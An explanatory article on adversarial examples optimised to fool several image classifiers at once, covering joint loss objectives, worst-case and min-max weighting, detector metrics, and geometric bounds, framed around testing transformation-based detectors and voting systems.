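# Adversarial examples that fool several classifiers at once, and their use in testing detectors

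## Adversarial examples and detectors that transform the input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In a typical demonstration, a photograph is changed too faintly for a person to notice, and a network that labelled the original correctly gives the altered copy an unrelated label. Most attacks work against one network at a time. A joint adversarial example has a single alteration optimised to fool several classifiers at once. Nesti, Biondi and Buttazzo (2021) call such inputs multi-network adversarial examples in *Detecting Adversarial Examples by Input Transformations, Defense Perturbations, and Voting*, and use them to test detectors that transform an image and check whether the prediction changes.

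### Classifiers, perturbations and access

A classifier maps an input to one label from a fixed list. For an image network, the input x is a vector of pixel intensities, scaled here from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 intensities. The network computes one raw score, called a logit, for each label. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive numbers that sum to 1. For example, logits of 2.2 and 0 become about (0.9, 0.1). Researchers usually treat this softmax output, written f(x), as a probability for each label, and the classifier's answer is the label with the highest probability.

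The perturbation r is the array of small changes that the attacker adds to the pixels, so the network receives x + r. Its L2 size is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Its L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value. The two measures can rank perturbations in opposite order. Shifting all 150,528 values by 0.01 gives an L-infinity size of 0.01 and an L2 size of about 3.9, whereas changing one value by 0.5 gives 0.5 on both. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that no measure of this kind matches human perception perfectly, so a stated bound is a convention about what counts as a slight change.

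In a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. An attacker with white-box access knows the network's architecture and parameters, and so can compute the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel on the output. An attacker with black-box access can at most submit inputs and read the answers. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) describes one way around this limit, which is to train a surrogate model, attack it, and rely on transfer. An adversarial example transfers when it also fools a model that it was not optimised against.

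Transfer depends heavily on whether the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, using 100 images and five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most untargeted examples optimised against one network also fooled another, which classified between 5 and 39 percent of them correctly. With targeted examples, a second network gave the attacker's chosen label at most 4 percent of the time. These perturbations were fairly large (a root-mean-square change of about 23 on the 0–255 pixel scale), and much smaller untargeted ones transferred poorly. An attacker who wants several networks to agree on one wrong label therefore has good reason to optimise against all of them.

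### The single-model objective

A single-model adversarial example is the solution, or an approximate solution, to an optimisation problem. In the form that Nesti and colleagues use, the attacker looks for the perturbation r that minimises

L(f(x + r), t) + k · ‖r‖₂²

Here t is the target label, L is a loss that falls as the network's output moves towards t, ‖r‖₂² is the squared L2 size of the perturbation, and k sets the weight given to that size. L is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to t, which is about 2.3 when the probability is 0.1 and about 0.1 when it is 0.9. The attacker computes the gradient of the expression with respect to every pixel, changes r by a small step in the direction that reduces the expression, and repeats this hundreds of times while keeping the pixels within their valid range.

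A larger k makes the perturbation fainter, but if k is too large, the perturbation no longer changes the label. Carlini and Wagner search for a good weighting for each image. Nesti and colleagues fix k at 0.01 for all images, so their perturbations are small but not the smallest possible.

The expression contains only one classifier and the untransformed image. An example made without regard to image transformations is a standard example. Adding loss terms for transformed copies of the image gives a transformation-robust example, which keeps its wrong label after shifting, blurring or added noise. Adding loss terms for further classifiers gives a joint example. Either addition can be made without the other, so a joint example can be standard or transformation-robust.

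Three attacks appear by name in most tests of detectors:

- L-BFGS, from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, minimises a weighted sum of loss and perturbation size, and takes its name from the optimisation routine that they ran. (Nesti and colleagues keep the name for the objective above with cross-entropy, although they ran a different optimiser, Adam.)
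- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss on the correct label.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack replaces cross-entropy with the gap between the largest other logit and the target's logit. In its basic setting this term falls to zero once the target label leads, and from then on the optimisation only shrinks the perturbation.

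### How the detector works

An input-transformation detector leaves the classifier unchanged and measures how far its output moves when the image changes a little. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the incoming image and keep the softmax output.
2. Transform the image, for instance by shifting it a few pixels, blurring it or adding noise, and run the classifier on the copy.
3. Measure the distance between the two outputs.
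4. Flag the image as adversarial if the distance exceeds a threshold, and accept it otherwise.

This method requires one extra run of the network and no retraining. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) uses the same method, with reduced colour depth and smoothing as the transformations.

For the distance, according to Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, detectors usually rely on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two outputs p and q it is the sum, over all labels, of pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ). It is zero when the outputs are identical, and its value depends on which output comes first. Suppose that a two-label classifier gives (0.9, 0.1) for an image and (0.3, 0.7) for the blurred copy. Then

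KL(image, copy) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.7) ≈ 0.79

KL(copy, image) = 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.9) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.1) ≈ 1.03

A detector that takes the larger value scores this image 1.03. An image whose output moves only from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.85, 0.15) scores about 0.012, so any threshold between the two scores separates the images. VisionGuard, an earlier detector built on JPEG compression, takes the smaller value, but Nesti and colleagues report that taking the larger one gave significantly better detection in all their experiments.

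The score measures the distance between outputs, so it can be small even when the label changes. If the classifier outputs (0.48, 0.52) for an adversarial image and (0.52, 0.48) for its blurred copy, blurring has restored the original label, but the score is only 0.003. A detector of this kind will miss that image at any usable threshold.

### Why standard examples are unstable

The method depends on the network's output staying steady when a clean image is transformed and changing when an adversarial image is transformed. Outputs for clean images are mostly steady, since a photograph of a dog is still recognisably a dog after a shift of five pixels, and developers often train networks on deformed copies of their images. There is direct evidence that outputs for standard adversarial examples change. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017)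 cites earlier work in which JPEG compression and rescaling partly removed adversarial perturbations, and the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that adversarial images lose much of their ability to fool classifiers when compressed.

Part of the reason is that the attack's objective rewards a wrong label on one exact array of pixels, but not on neighbouring arrays. The rest has to do with why such a small change can matter at all, which Goodfellow and colleagues attribute to the near-linear behaviour of networks. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs with average weight magnitude m, and the attacker moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by εmn. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and an ε of 0.004 (about one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image), the score rises by 6,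 which multiplies the odds of a label by about 400. Random noise of the same size changes the score by zero on average, because the increases and decreases cancel.

On this account, the perturbation works because it is aligned with the weights. Blurring averages neighbouring changes of opposite sign, and a shift moves each change onto a weight for which the attacker did not choose it, so both should weaken the attack while preserving the main shapes in the picture. The effect of added noise is harder to explain this way because noise leaves the aligned changes in place. It fits better with Szegedy and colleagues' description of adversarial examples as lying in "pockets" of the input space that random sampling around an image rarely finds. If the pockets are that small, a random step away from an adversarial example will often leave its pocket. Both arguments are informal, and they suggest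 only that these transformations tend to weaken attacks.

The detector measures how stable the classifier's output is when the image is transformed, so it can miss an adversarial image whose wrong label is stable. If an attacker makes a transformation-robust example whose output changes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.85, 0.15) under the transformation, where the first label is the false one, the detector gives it the same score, 0.012, as the clean image above.

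### Voting on labels and voting on flags

Some safety-critical systems run several networks and take the majority output, so that one network's mistake does little harm. With three networks, two must agree. "Voting" can refer to two different arrangements, and researchers do not always distinguish them when reporting experiments.

In a vote on the label, each network names a class and the system outputs the class that at least two of them name. A single-model example that fools only one network is outvoted. In a vote on the flag, each network has its own transformation detector with its own threshold, and the system treats the image as adversarial if at least two detectors flag it. Nesti and colleagues use the vote on the label to motivate their voting system, but they measure the performance only of the vote on the flag.

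If an adversarial image of a stop sign fools only one of three networks, the label vote still returns "stop sign". That network's detector may well flag the image, but the other two networks are behaving normally, so the flag vote probably accepts it. This does little harm because the label is right. If a joint adversarial example makes all three networks classify the sign as "speed limit", the label vote is unanimously wrong, and the system is protected only if at least two detectors flag the image.

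Voting helps most when the detectors fail independently. If each of three detectors caught 90 percent of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 10 percent of clean ones, independently of the others, a majority vote would catch 97.2 percent and wrongly flag 2.8 percent. Real detectors will fall short of this to the extent that the same images fool several of them, and a joint example gives all three the same perturbation.

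### Measuring a detector

The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Lowering the detection threshold raises both rates.

Suppose three adversarial images score 1.03, 0.40 and 0.003, and three clean ones score 0.30, 0.05 and 0.012. A threshold of 0.35 gives a true-positive rate of two thirds and a false-positive rate of zero. Lowering the threshold to 0.04 catches no more adversarial images but raises the false-positive rate to two thirds.

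The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under it. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly drawn adversarial input scores higher than a randomly drawn clean one. In the small example, the adversarial image scores higher in six of the nine pairs of adversarial and clean images, so the AUC is about 0.67. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank clean inputs above adversarial ones, which can happen here when adversarial images are more stable under the transformation than clean ones.

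Nesti and colleagues consider an AUC of 0.95 or more satisfactory. They also note that curves with quite different shapes can have the same area when detection is poor, and that the AUC gives no information about the fixed threshold a detector needs for each network when in use.

### From spam filters to joint examples

Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, date the first publication on attacks against learned classifiers to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues fooled linear spam filters by editing the text of e-mails. The edits in that early literature could be extensive. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes people can hardly see make deep image networks fail, and they called the altered images "adversarial examples". They also found that these changes can transfer from one network to another. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, perturbations made for one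 small network led another to misclassify 20 percent of the images, while random noise of larger average size caused no errors.

Optimising against several models began as a way to improve transfer. Liu, Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2017) reasoned that an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They optimised targeted examples against four of their five networks and tested them on the fifth, which gave the target label for between 11 and 46 percent of the images, depending on which network they had left out. The perturbations were somewhat larger than those made on a single network, but enlarging the single-network perturbations had not made their target labels transfer. Clarifai.com, a commercial service whose models and training data the researchers did not know, returned labels close to the target for 18 percent of the examples optimised against several networks,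 compared with 2 percent of those made on a single network.

Nesti and colleagues used joint optimisation for a different purpose in 2021, in a paper that appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* in 2023. Their attacker has white-box access to every network in the voting system, so they were not aiming for transfer to an unknown model. They acknowledge that an example made for one network may also fool the others, but they wanted images that were adversarial for all three at once so that the same set could test each network's detector separately as well as the majority vote.

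## Optimising one perturbation against several classifiers

### What counts as success

Before computing a joint perturbation, a tester has to decide which outcome counts as a success. The perturbation may have to fool one network, a majority or all of them, and the fooled networks may or may not have to give the same wrong label. In a system that votes on labels, these goals lead to different outputs. Suppose that three networks classify an altered picture of a stop sign:

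| Network A | Network B | Network C | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| speed limit | stop | stop | stop |
| speed limit | speed limit | stop | speed limit |
| speed limit | yield | no entry | none |
| speed limit | speed limit | speed limit | speed limit |

When the three networks give three different wrong labels, all of them are fooled, but the system has no majority and does not act on a false label. To make the system act on one, the attacker needs two networks to give the same wrong label.

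Suppose a tester attacks the system with images that fool only network A and measures how often the system avoids a wrong output. That rate will be high even if the detectors never flag anything, because the vote corrects A's error. If the images instead make all three networks output the attacker's label, the vote cannot correct the error, so the rate depends only on the detectors.

Fooling all three networks is the strictest goal, but the resulting images can be easier to flag than those that fool only two. In the earlier example of three independent detectors with rates of 90 and 10 percent, the majority flags 97.2 percent of the images that fool all three networks, but only 82.8 percent of those that fool two and leave the third unaffected. The label vote is wrong in both cases, so an attacker may do better by leaving one network alone. A thorough test of a voting system would include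 both kinds of image.

### The joint objective

For M networks f₁ to f_M and one shared target label t, Nesti and colleagues minimise the following expression, to which they add further terms when the example must also survive transformations:

L(f₁(x + r), t) + … + L(f_M(x + r), t) + k · ‖r‖₂²

The same perturbation r appears in every term. The attacker minimises the expression with the same loop as for a single model, but each step runs a forward and a backward pass through all M networks and moves r against the sum of their loss gradients and the size term's gradient, 2kr. If two networks need opposite changes to a pixel, their gradients partly cancel, so the perturbation grows mainly where the gradients agree or where one is much larger than the others. With k fixed, the size term also has less weight relative to three losses than to one, which by itself allows a larger perturbation.

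A shared target label helps because every loss term then pushes towards the same wrong answer, and it is easy to check whether all M networks output t. An untargeted attack only pushes the networks away from the correct label, so they may output different wrong ones. Nesti and colleagues left out FGSM, which is untargeted, partly because they would have had to filter its images for those that happened to fool all three networks. However, results for targeted examples do not establish how well a detector handles untargeted ones.

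### Averaging probabilities, logits or losses

Adding the losses is one of three common ways to combine networks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, credit Liu, Chen and colleagues with averaging probabilities, and later work by Dong and colleagues with averaging logits and averaging losses. All three methods give a single number to minimise, but they differ in how much each network influences the perturbation.

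A small example with three networks, each choosing between two labels, shows the difference. A network's margin is the target label's logit minus the correct label's logit, so the network is fooled when its margin is positive. The margins are +6 for network A, +6 for B and −3 for C, so only C is still correct. In the table, "pull" is the rate at which the combined loss falls as one network's margin rises.

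| What is combined | Combined loss | Pull on A and on B | Pull on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 0.38 | 0.0012 | 0.022 |
| Average of logits | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Sum of losses | 3.05 | 0.0025 | 0.95 |

With averaged logits, the average margin is +3 and the loss is close to zero, although C still classifies the input correctly. The pull is equal on all three networks, so it is as strong on the two that are already fooled as on the one that is not. With averaged probabilities, the pull is strongest on C in this example, but it weakens as a network's margin becomes more negative. If C's margin were −8, the pull on it would drop to about 0.00017, a seventh of the pull on A. The sum of losses avoids this problem, because its pull on a network approaches its maximum of 1 as the margin becomes more negative.

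Adding the losses is therefore the sensible default for a tester who has to fool every network on a list. Most of the researchers who developed these methods wanted perturbations that transfer to an unknown network, and the example does not show which method does that best.

### Checking each network separately

Even the sum of losses can be a misleading measure of success. Suppose one perturbation has cross-entropy losses for the target label of 0.01, 0.01 and 1.2 on three networks, for a total of 1.22. The third network assigns the target a probability of only about 0.30 (e^−1.2) and may still assign the correct label a probability of up to 0.70. Another perturbation has a loss of 0.5 on each network, for a total of 1.5. Each network then assigns the target a probability of about 0.61, so this perturbation fools all three despite its larger total.

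A loss below 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, guarantees success on a network because the target label then has more than half of the probability. Above that value, the perturbation may or may not succeed. With a thousand labels, for example, the target can lead with a probability of 0.3 if the rest is spread thinly across the other labels. The only reliable check is the label each network outputs.

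The same problem arises when a tester summarises results over many images. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization*, Bui, Le and colleagues (2023) report the success rate on each network, the average of those rates, and the share of images that fool all the networks at once, which they consider the most important of the three. The average does not determine that share. If 90 percent of the images fool each of three networks, between 70 and 90 percent fool all three, depending on whether the attack fails on the same images for each network. Bui and colleagues count any wrong label as a success, so a tester would need a stricter measure for a system that votes on labels.

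When a source gives only a success rate for each network, subtracting the sum of the failure rates from 100 percent gives a lower limit on the share of images that fool every network. Wang, Ge and colleagues attacked four convolutional networks together on 1,000 images, weighting the networks equally and changing pixel values by up to 16 steps on the 0–255 scale. The untargeted success rates were 99.4, 100, 99.9 and 99.5 percent. The failure rates add up to 1.2 percent, so at least 98.8 percent of the images fooled all four networks.

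### Choosing a perturbation for the worst case

Equal weights treat every network alike, however hard it is to fool. The alternative is to judge an attack by its result on the most resistant network. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, formulate this as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A learner picks a classifier c from a finite set C, and an attacker picks a perturbation v with an L2 size of at most ε. The attacker scores 1 if c misclassifies x + v and 0 otherwise. Both players may choose at random, and the attacker's best strategy is the probability distribution q over perturbations that achieves

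max over q, min over c in C, of E[ℓ(c, x + v, y)], with v drawn from q

Here y is the correct label, ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and E is the expected value. The inner minimum means the learner responds to q with the classifier that q fools least often.

An attack that fools the average of the classifiers may still leave the learner a correct one to choose. Suppose the margins of five classifiers, where a positive margin means the classifier is fooled, are +9, −2, −2, −2 and −2. The average is +0.2, so the averaged classifier is fooled, but four of the five members are still correct and the learner can pick any of them. Perdomo and Singer conclude that such an attack can be arbitrarily ineffective. They also point out that a classifier that is already fooled still contributes to the average's gradient, which can steer the search away from perturbations that would fool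 the rest.

Sometimes no single perturbation within the size limit fools every classifier. Suppose there are two classifiers, A and B, and one perturbation fools only A while another fools only B. If the attacker always uses the same perturbation, the learner can use the classifier it doesn't fool. An attacker who chooses between the two perturbations by tossing a coin fools either classifier half of the time. With three classifiers and three perturbations that each fool a different pair, choosing among the perturbations with equal probability fools each classifier two thirds of the time. If one perturbation within the limit fools all the classifiers, it is optimal and the attacker doesn't need to randomise.

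This part of the argument applies to a learner who uses one classifier for each input. A voting system runs all its networks on the same image, and choosing a perturbation at random does not make it fool more of them. *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) also distinguishes between sampling a classifier and taking a vote. In its version of the game, where the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering inputs, an attack that works on all classifiers is never optimal against any one of them. Here "all" means every possible classifier, so the result does not rule out a perturbation that works well on three particular networks.

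### Computing the worst-case attack

Perdomo and Singer find the attacker's strategy using multiplicative weights updates, an established method for solving zero-sum games. The algorithm starts by giving all n classifiers equal weight. It then repeatedly finds the perturbation that maximises the weighted loss, multiplies each classifier's weight by (1 − β) raised to the power of that classifier's loss, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

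With β = 0.2 and three classifiers, a perturbation that fools A and B but not C changes the weights from one third each to about 0.31, 0.31 and 0.38, so the next perturbation gives more priority to C. At the end, the attacker draws at random from all the perturbations found. If the losses lie between 0 and 1 and the algorithm solves each round exactly, the result for n classifiers is within δ of the best achievable score after about 4 ln(n)/δ² rounds. For five classifiers and δ = 0.1, that is about 640 rounds, but Perdomo and Singer ran only 30 and found that the method converged much faster than the theory guarantees.

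Finding the best perturbation for given weights is the hard step, but it can be done exactly for linear classifiers. With n classifiers and k labels, the input space divides into at most kⁿ convex regions, one for each combination of labels the classifiers can assign. The algorithm computes the shortest perturbation into each region, discards those that are too large, and keeps the one with the highest weighted loss. Three classifiers with ten labels give at most 1,000 regions, which is manageable, but the number grows exponentially with the number of classifiers.

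Perdomo and Singer argue that this growth is unavoidable in general. They prove that a closely related problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof encodes the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some numbers in a set add up to a given total. Each number becomes the weight of one classifier, and each classifier depends on a different coordinate of the input, so the attacker can fool any chosen subset. Finding a perturbation with a weighted loss of exactly B then means finding numbers that add up to B. However, the attacker can easily fool every classifier at once in this construction, so the proof shows that it is hard to hit an exact loss, which is weaker than showing that it is hard to find the strongest attack.

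The regions of a neural network are not convex, so the exact method is intractable even for a few networks. Perdomo and Singer instead use projected gradient descent, which takes gradient steps and pulls the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the size limit. They minimise a weighted sum of the networks' losses. Each loss becomes zero once its network is wrong, so a fooled network no longer influences the direction of the search. They prove that this method comes arbitrarily close to the optimum for linear two-label classifiers whenever some perturbation within the limit fools all of them, but they have no such guarantee for neural networks. In a targeted attack, the Carlini-Wagner loss in its basic setting also becomes zero once the network outputs the target label.

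### How much the worst-case method gained

Perdomo and Singer tested the method on five ImageNet networks (ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG13, VGG19 and DenseNet161), using 100 images that all five classified correctly and an L2 limit of 0.8. The table gives the accuracy that remained after each attack. The highest accuracy is that of the most accurate network on each image, averaged over the images.

| Attack | Average accuracy | Highest accuracy |
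|---|---|---|
| Best attack on a single network | 70.2% | 99% |
| Attack on the averaged logits | 26.2% | 55% |
| Sum of losses, equal weights | 16.2% | 36% |
| Multiplicative weights, 30 rounds | 15.1% | 24.2% |

For the attacks that produce one perturbation per image, the highest accuracy is the share of images on which at least one network was still right. The best single-network attack thus fooled all five networks on only 1 percent of the images, compared with 45 percent for the averaged logits and 64 percent for the equally weighted sum. But the equally weighted sum's average accuracy of 16.2 percent corresponds to an average success rate of almost 84 percent, 20 points above the rate at which it fooled all five.

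The improvement from averaged logits to summed losses agrees with the analysis of pulls above, but some of it may come from the larger number of steps. For the attack on the logits, Perdomo and Singer started from a published setting of five steps and tried only nearby values, whereas the attack on the losses took 40.

The 24.2 percent in the last row is an average over random draws from 30 perturbations, so it does not mean that a single perturbation fooled all five networks on 75.8 percent of the images. Some of the gain over 36 percent may come from better perturbations and some from randomising, which does not help against a vote. A tester using the method on a voting system would check the 30 perturbations for each image and keep one that fools every network, if any does.

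In an experiment with linear classifiers, multiplicative weights worked much better when each round was solved exactly than when it was solved by gradient descent. Perdomo and Singer trained five classifiers on the digits 0, 1 and 2, and hid a random 75 percent of the pixels from each so that they would rely on different parts of the image. With exact solutions, multiplicative weights reduced the highest accuracy among the five from 30 percent in the first round to 16.8 percent. With gradient descent, it reached only 52 percent, only slightly better than the 55 percent achieved by attacking the averaged classifier. The attack on the averaged classifier needed a perturbation about 60 percent larger to match the exact method.

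### Min-max attacks and adaptive weights

A voting system calls for a single perturbation that does well on the hardest network. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, compute one by solving

min over r, max over w, of w₁F₁(r) + … + w_K F_K(r) − (γ/2) · ‖w − 1/K‖₂²

F₁ to F_K are the attack losses on K networks, the perturbation r stays within a fixed size limit, and the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. The last term penalises unequal weights, and γ controls how strongly. Without this term, the maximum would put all the weight on whichever network had the largest loss, and the weight could jump between networks from one step to the next, making the optimisation unstable.

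For the losses of 0.01, 0.01 and 1.2 used earlier, the maximising weights are about 0.29, 0.29 and 0.41 when γ is 10, and about 0.14, 0.14 and 0.73 when γ is 2. When γ is 1, the third network receives all the weight. When γ is very large, the attack is effectively the equally weighted one.

The algorithm alternates between one gradient step on the perturbation and one on the weights, so it takes little more computation than the ordinary joint attack. Wang, Zhang and colleagues prove that it converges to a stationary point if the losses are smooth and the set of allowed perturbations is convex. Some network may still classify correctly at a stationary point, so each network still has to be checked. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they report average improvements of 9 to 35 percent over a conventional gradient attack for the three kinds of attack they studied: several models,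 several images and several transformations. A tester can also use the final weights to see which network was hardest to fool.

Bui and colleagues weight each network by whether the attack has fooled it rather than by the size of its loss. At each step they check which networks the current image fools, and add a penalty that is zero only when the networks not yet fooled hold all the weight. This avoids putting effort into a network that already gives a wrong answer, even if its loss is high. A second term favours a direction that improves the attack on every network, which helps the attack keep fooling the networks it has already fooled.

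More recent methods adjust the weights or gradients mainly to improve transfer. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines gradients from the image areas a network relies on with those from areas it largely ignores. Used with a basic iterative attack, this method fooled unseen vision transformers 46.7 percent of the time on average, compared with 20.3 percent for equal weighting and 30.8 and 32.6 percent for two earlier adaptive methods, AdaEA and SMER.

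The 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues found little benefit from adaptive weighting. They describe equal weights as suboptimal, but the average success rate over all the networks and defences tested was 66.8 percent for equal weights, 67.1 for AdaEA and 65.3 for SMER. CWA, another method that adjusts the gradients, averaged 59.7 percent. It fooled one of the four networks it was optimised against only 87.1 percent of the time, compared with 99.4 percent for equal weights. All four of those networks were convolutional, whereas Zou and colleagues focused on combining convolutional networks with transformers, whose gradients differ more. That may explain why adaptive methods gained so much more in Zou and colleagues' experiments.

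In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) address such differences while designing painted textures that hide vehicles from several object detectors, which locate and name objects in an image. At every step they recompute the weights, giving more to detectors whose loss remains high, and realign gradients that point in conflicting directions. They argue that conflicts are especially severe in their setting because a physical texture has few parameters to adjust. Their method may therefore help less when an attacker can change every pixel of a digital image.

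For a tester with full access to the networks, the value of unequal weights seems to depend on how hard the joint attack is. Bui and colleagues found that attacks on ordinarily trained models almost always succeeded, so they ran their comparisons on models trained to resist adversarial examples. The benchmark's equally weighted attack also left little room for improvement on the networks it targeted, but it allowed perturbations with an L2 size of up to about 24, some 30 times the limit in Perdomo and Singer's experiment. In that experiment, equal weights failed to fool all five networks on 36 percent of the images. A tester can reasonably start with the plain sum of losses, check every network on every image, and use min-max or success-based weights for the images that still don't fool every network.

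## How a joint perturbation differs from a single-model one

A perturbation that fools several networks at once must fool each of them, so it is at least as large as the smallest perturbation that fools the most resistant one. How much larger it must be depends on whether the networks respond to similar changes in the image, and can be calculated exactly for linear classifiers.

### The smallest joint perturbation for linear classifiers

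A linear classifier with two labels divides the input space with a flat boundary. Let m be an input's distance from the boundary, and let u be the unit normal pointing from the input toward the boundary. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary is then m·u. Any other perturbation r reaches it if u · r, the distance r moves the input along u, is at least m.

Now add a second classifier whose boundary is also at distance m, with its unit normal at an angle t to the first. A joint perturbation needs u₁ · r ≥ m and u₂ · r ≥ m, which together give (u₁ + u₂) · r ≥ 2m. A dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, and u₁ + u₂ has length √(2 + 2 cos t), so

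‖r‖ ≥ m · √(2 / (1 + cos t))

A perturbation in the direction u₁ + u₂ achieves this minimum, because it approaches both boundaries at the same rate. The last column of the table gives the alternative of lengthening the first classifier's own perturbation, m·u₁, until it also reaches the second boundary.

| Angle between normals | Smallest joint perturbation | Lengthened single-model perturbation |
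|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00m | 1.00m |
| 60° | 1.15m | 2.00m |
| 90° | 1.41m | impossible |
| 120° | 2.00m | impossible |
| 180° | impossible | impossible |

When the directions to the two models' boundaries are 90 degrees apart, a single-model perturbation runs parallel to the second boundary and cannot reach it at any length. A joint perturbation crosses both boundaries and is only 41 percent longer than the one that crosses the first. The joint perturbation therefore differs in direction as well as in size. At 180 degrees, every step towards one boundary leads away from the other.

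The same argument works for M classifiers whose normals all have the same cosine c with one another. The smallest joint perturbation has length s·m, where

s = √(M / (1 + (M − 1)c))

| Number of classifiers | s for c = 0.5 | s for c = 0.1 | s for c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.58 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 2.29 | 3.16 |
| no limit on the number | 1.41 | 3.16 | no upper bound |

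When the cosine c is positive, the relative length s levels off at 1/√c as classifiers are added. With a cosine of 0.5, going from three classifiers to ten lengthens the perturbation by only 10 percent. An attacker therefore needs only a slightly larger perturbation to fool additional classifiers that share directions, and a designer who adds networks to a voting system gains much more from their differences than from their number.

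If classifiers' normals point in very different directions, there may be no joint perturbation for all of them, even when every pair has one. For example, if three classifiers have normals in a plane, each at 120 degrees to the other two, the normals add up to zero. The distances that any r moves the input along them then also add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. An attacker can fool any two of these classifiers with a perturbation of length 2m, but never all three. Fooling two is still enough to win a majority vote.

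The size of a joint perturbation also depends on how far the input is from each boundary. If the boundaries' normals are 60 degrees apart, the first classifier's own perturbation, of length m, moves the input m/2 along the second normal. If the second boundary is at most m/2 away, the same perturbation fools both classifiers.

### Where deep networks depart from this picture

The boundary of a deep network is curved, so its normal changes from place to place. The gradient at an image can be a poor guide to how the loss changes even very close to that image. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2018) found that adding adversarial examples from fast single-step attacks to a network's training data, a form of adversarial training, produced small, sharp curves in the loss around the data points. These curves spoiled the linear approximation that such attacks rely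 on, but taking a small random step before computing the gradient made the attack powerful again. The angle between two models' gradients at a clean image may therefore be a poor guide to how large a joint perturbation must be.

Measurements on ImageNet networks confirm that the angle between two networks' gradients can be a poor guide to whether a perturbation will fool both. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks were orthogonal. If the networks were linear, perturbations made for one would never fool another, yet most of the untargeted examples in the same experiments did. In another test, they moved images along a gradient direction computed on VGG-16 until ResNet-152 misclassified them too. This worked on every image, but the hardest needed a root-mean-square change of about 81 on the 0–255 scale. A change that large badly damages a picture in any direction,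 so the hardest cases are weak evidence of a shared weakness.

Part of the discrepancy may come from the size of the perturbations. A root-mean-square change below 2 was enough to fool the network under attack, but the examples that transferred had changes of about 23. A linear perturbation more than eleven times as long as needed to cross one boundary will also cross a second boundary at the same distance if the angle between their normals is below about 85 degrees. Two random directions in an image with 150,528 values would be much closer to perpendicular than that. Liu, Chen and colleagues also found that the networks' decision boundaries align well, which the gradient at a single point does not capture.

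An untargeted attack on an ImageNet network succeeds if the network outputs any of the 999 wrong labels, and two networks attacked together may output different ones. A targeted joint attack needs an input that every network assigns the same target label, so its difficulty depends on how much the networks' regions for that label overlap.

### What fooling a set of digit classifiers cost

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, measured how large a perturbation a joint attack needs against a defence that Abbasi and Gagné had designed for MNIST. The defence combines a generalist network, which recognises all ten digits, with ten pairs of specialists, one pair for each digit. In each pair, one specialist learns the digits that attacks most often turn that digit into, and the other learns the remaining digits. Exactly one specialist in each pair can therefore output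 the attacker's target digit, so an attacker who wants every network that can output the target to do so must fool ten specialists and the generalist.

The attack used the joint objective for the applicable networks, with the weight on the losses instead of on the size. It succeeded on every image, with a randomly chosen target class for each. The mean L2 size was 2.50, a root-mean-square change of about 9 percent of the brightness range. He and colleagues report that this was 81.2 percent more than for a single classifier. If the eleven networks were linear, with orthogonal normals and equal distances to their decision boundaries, the increase would have been 232 percent. In the same linear model, an increase of 81 percent corresponds to the normals having the same cosine, about 0.24, between every pair.

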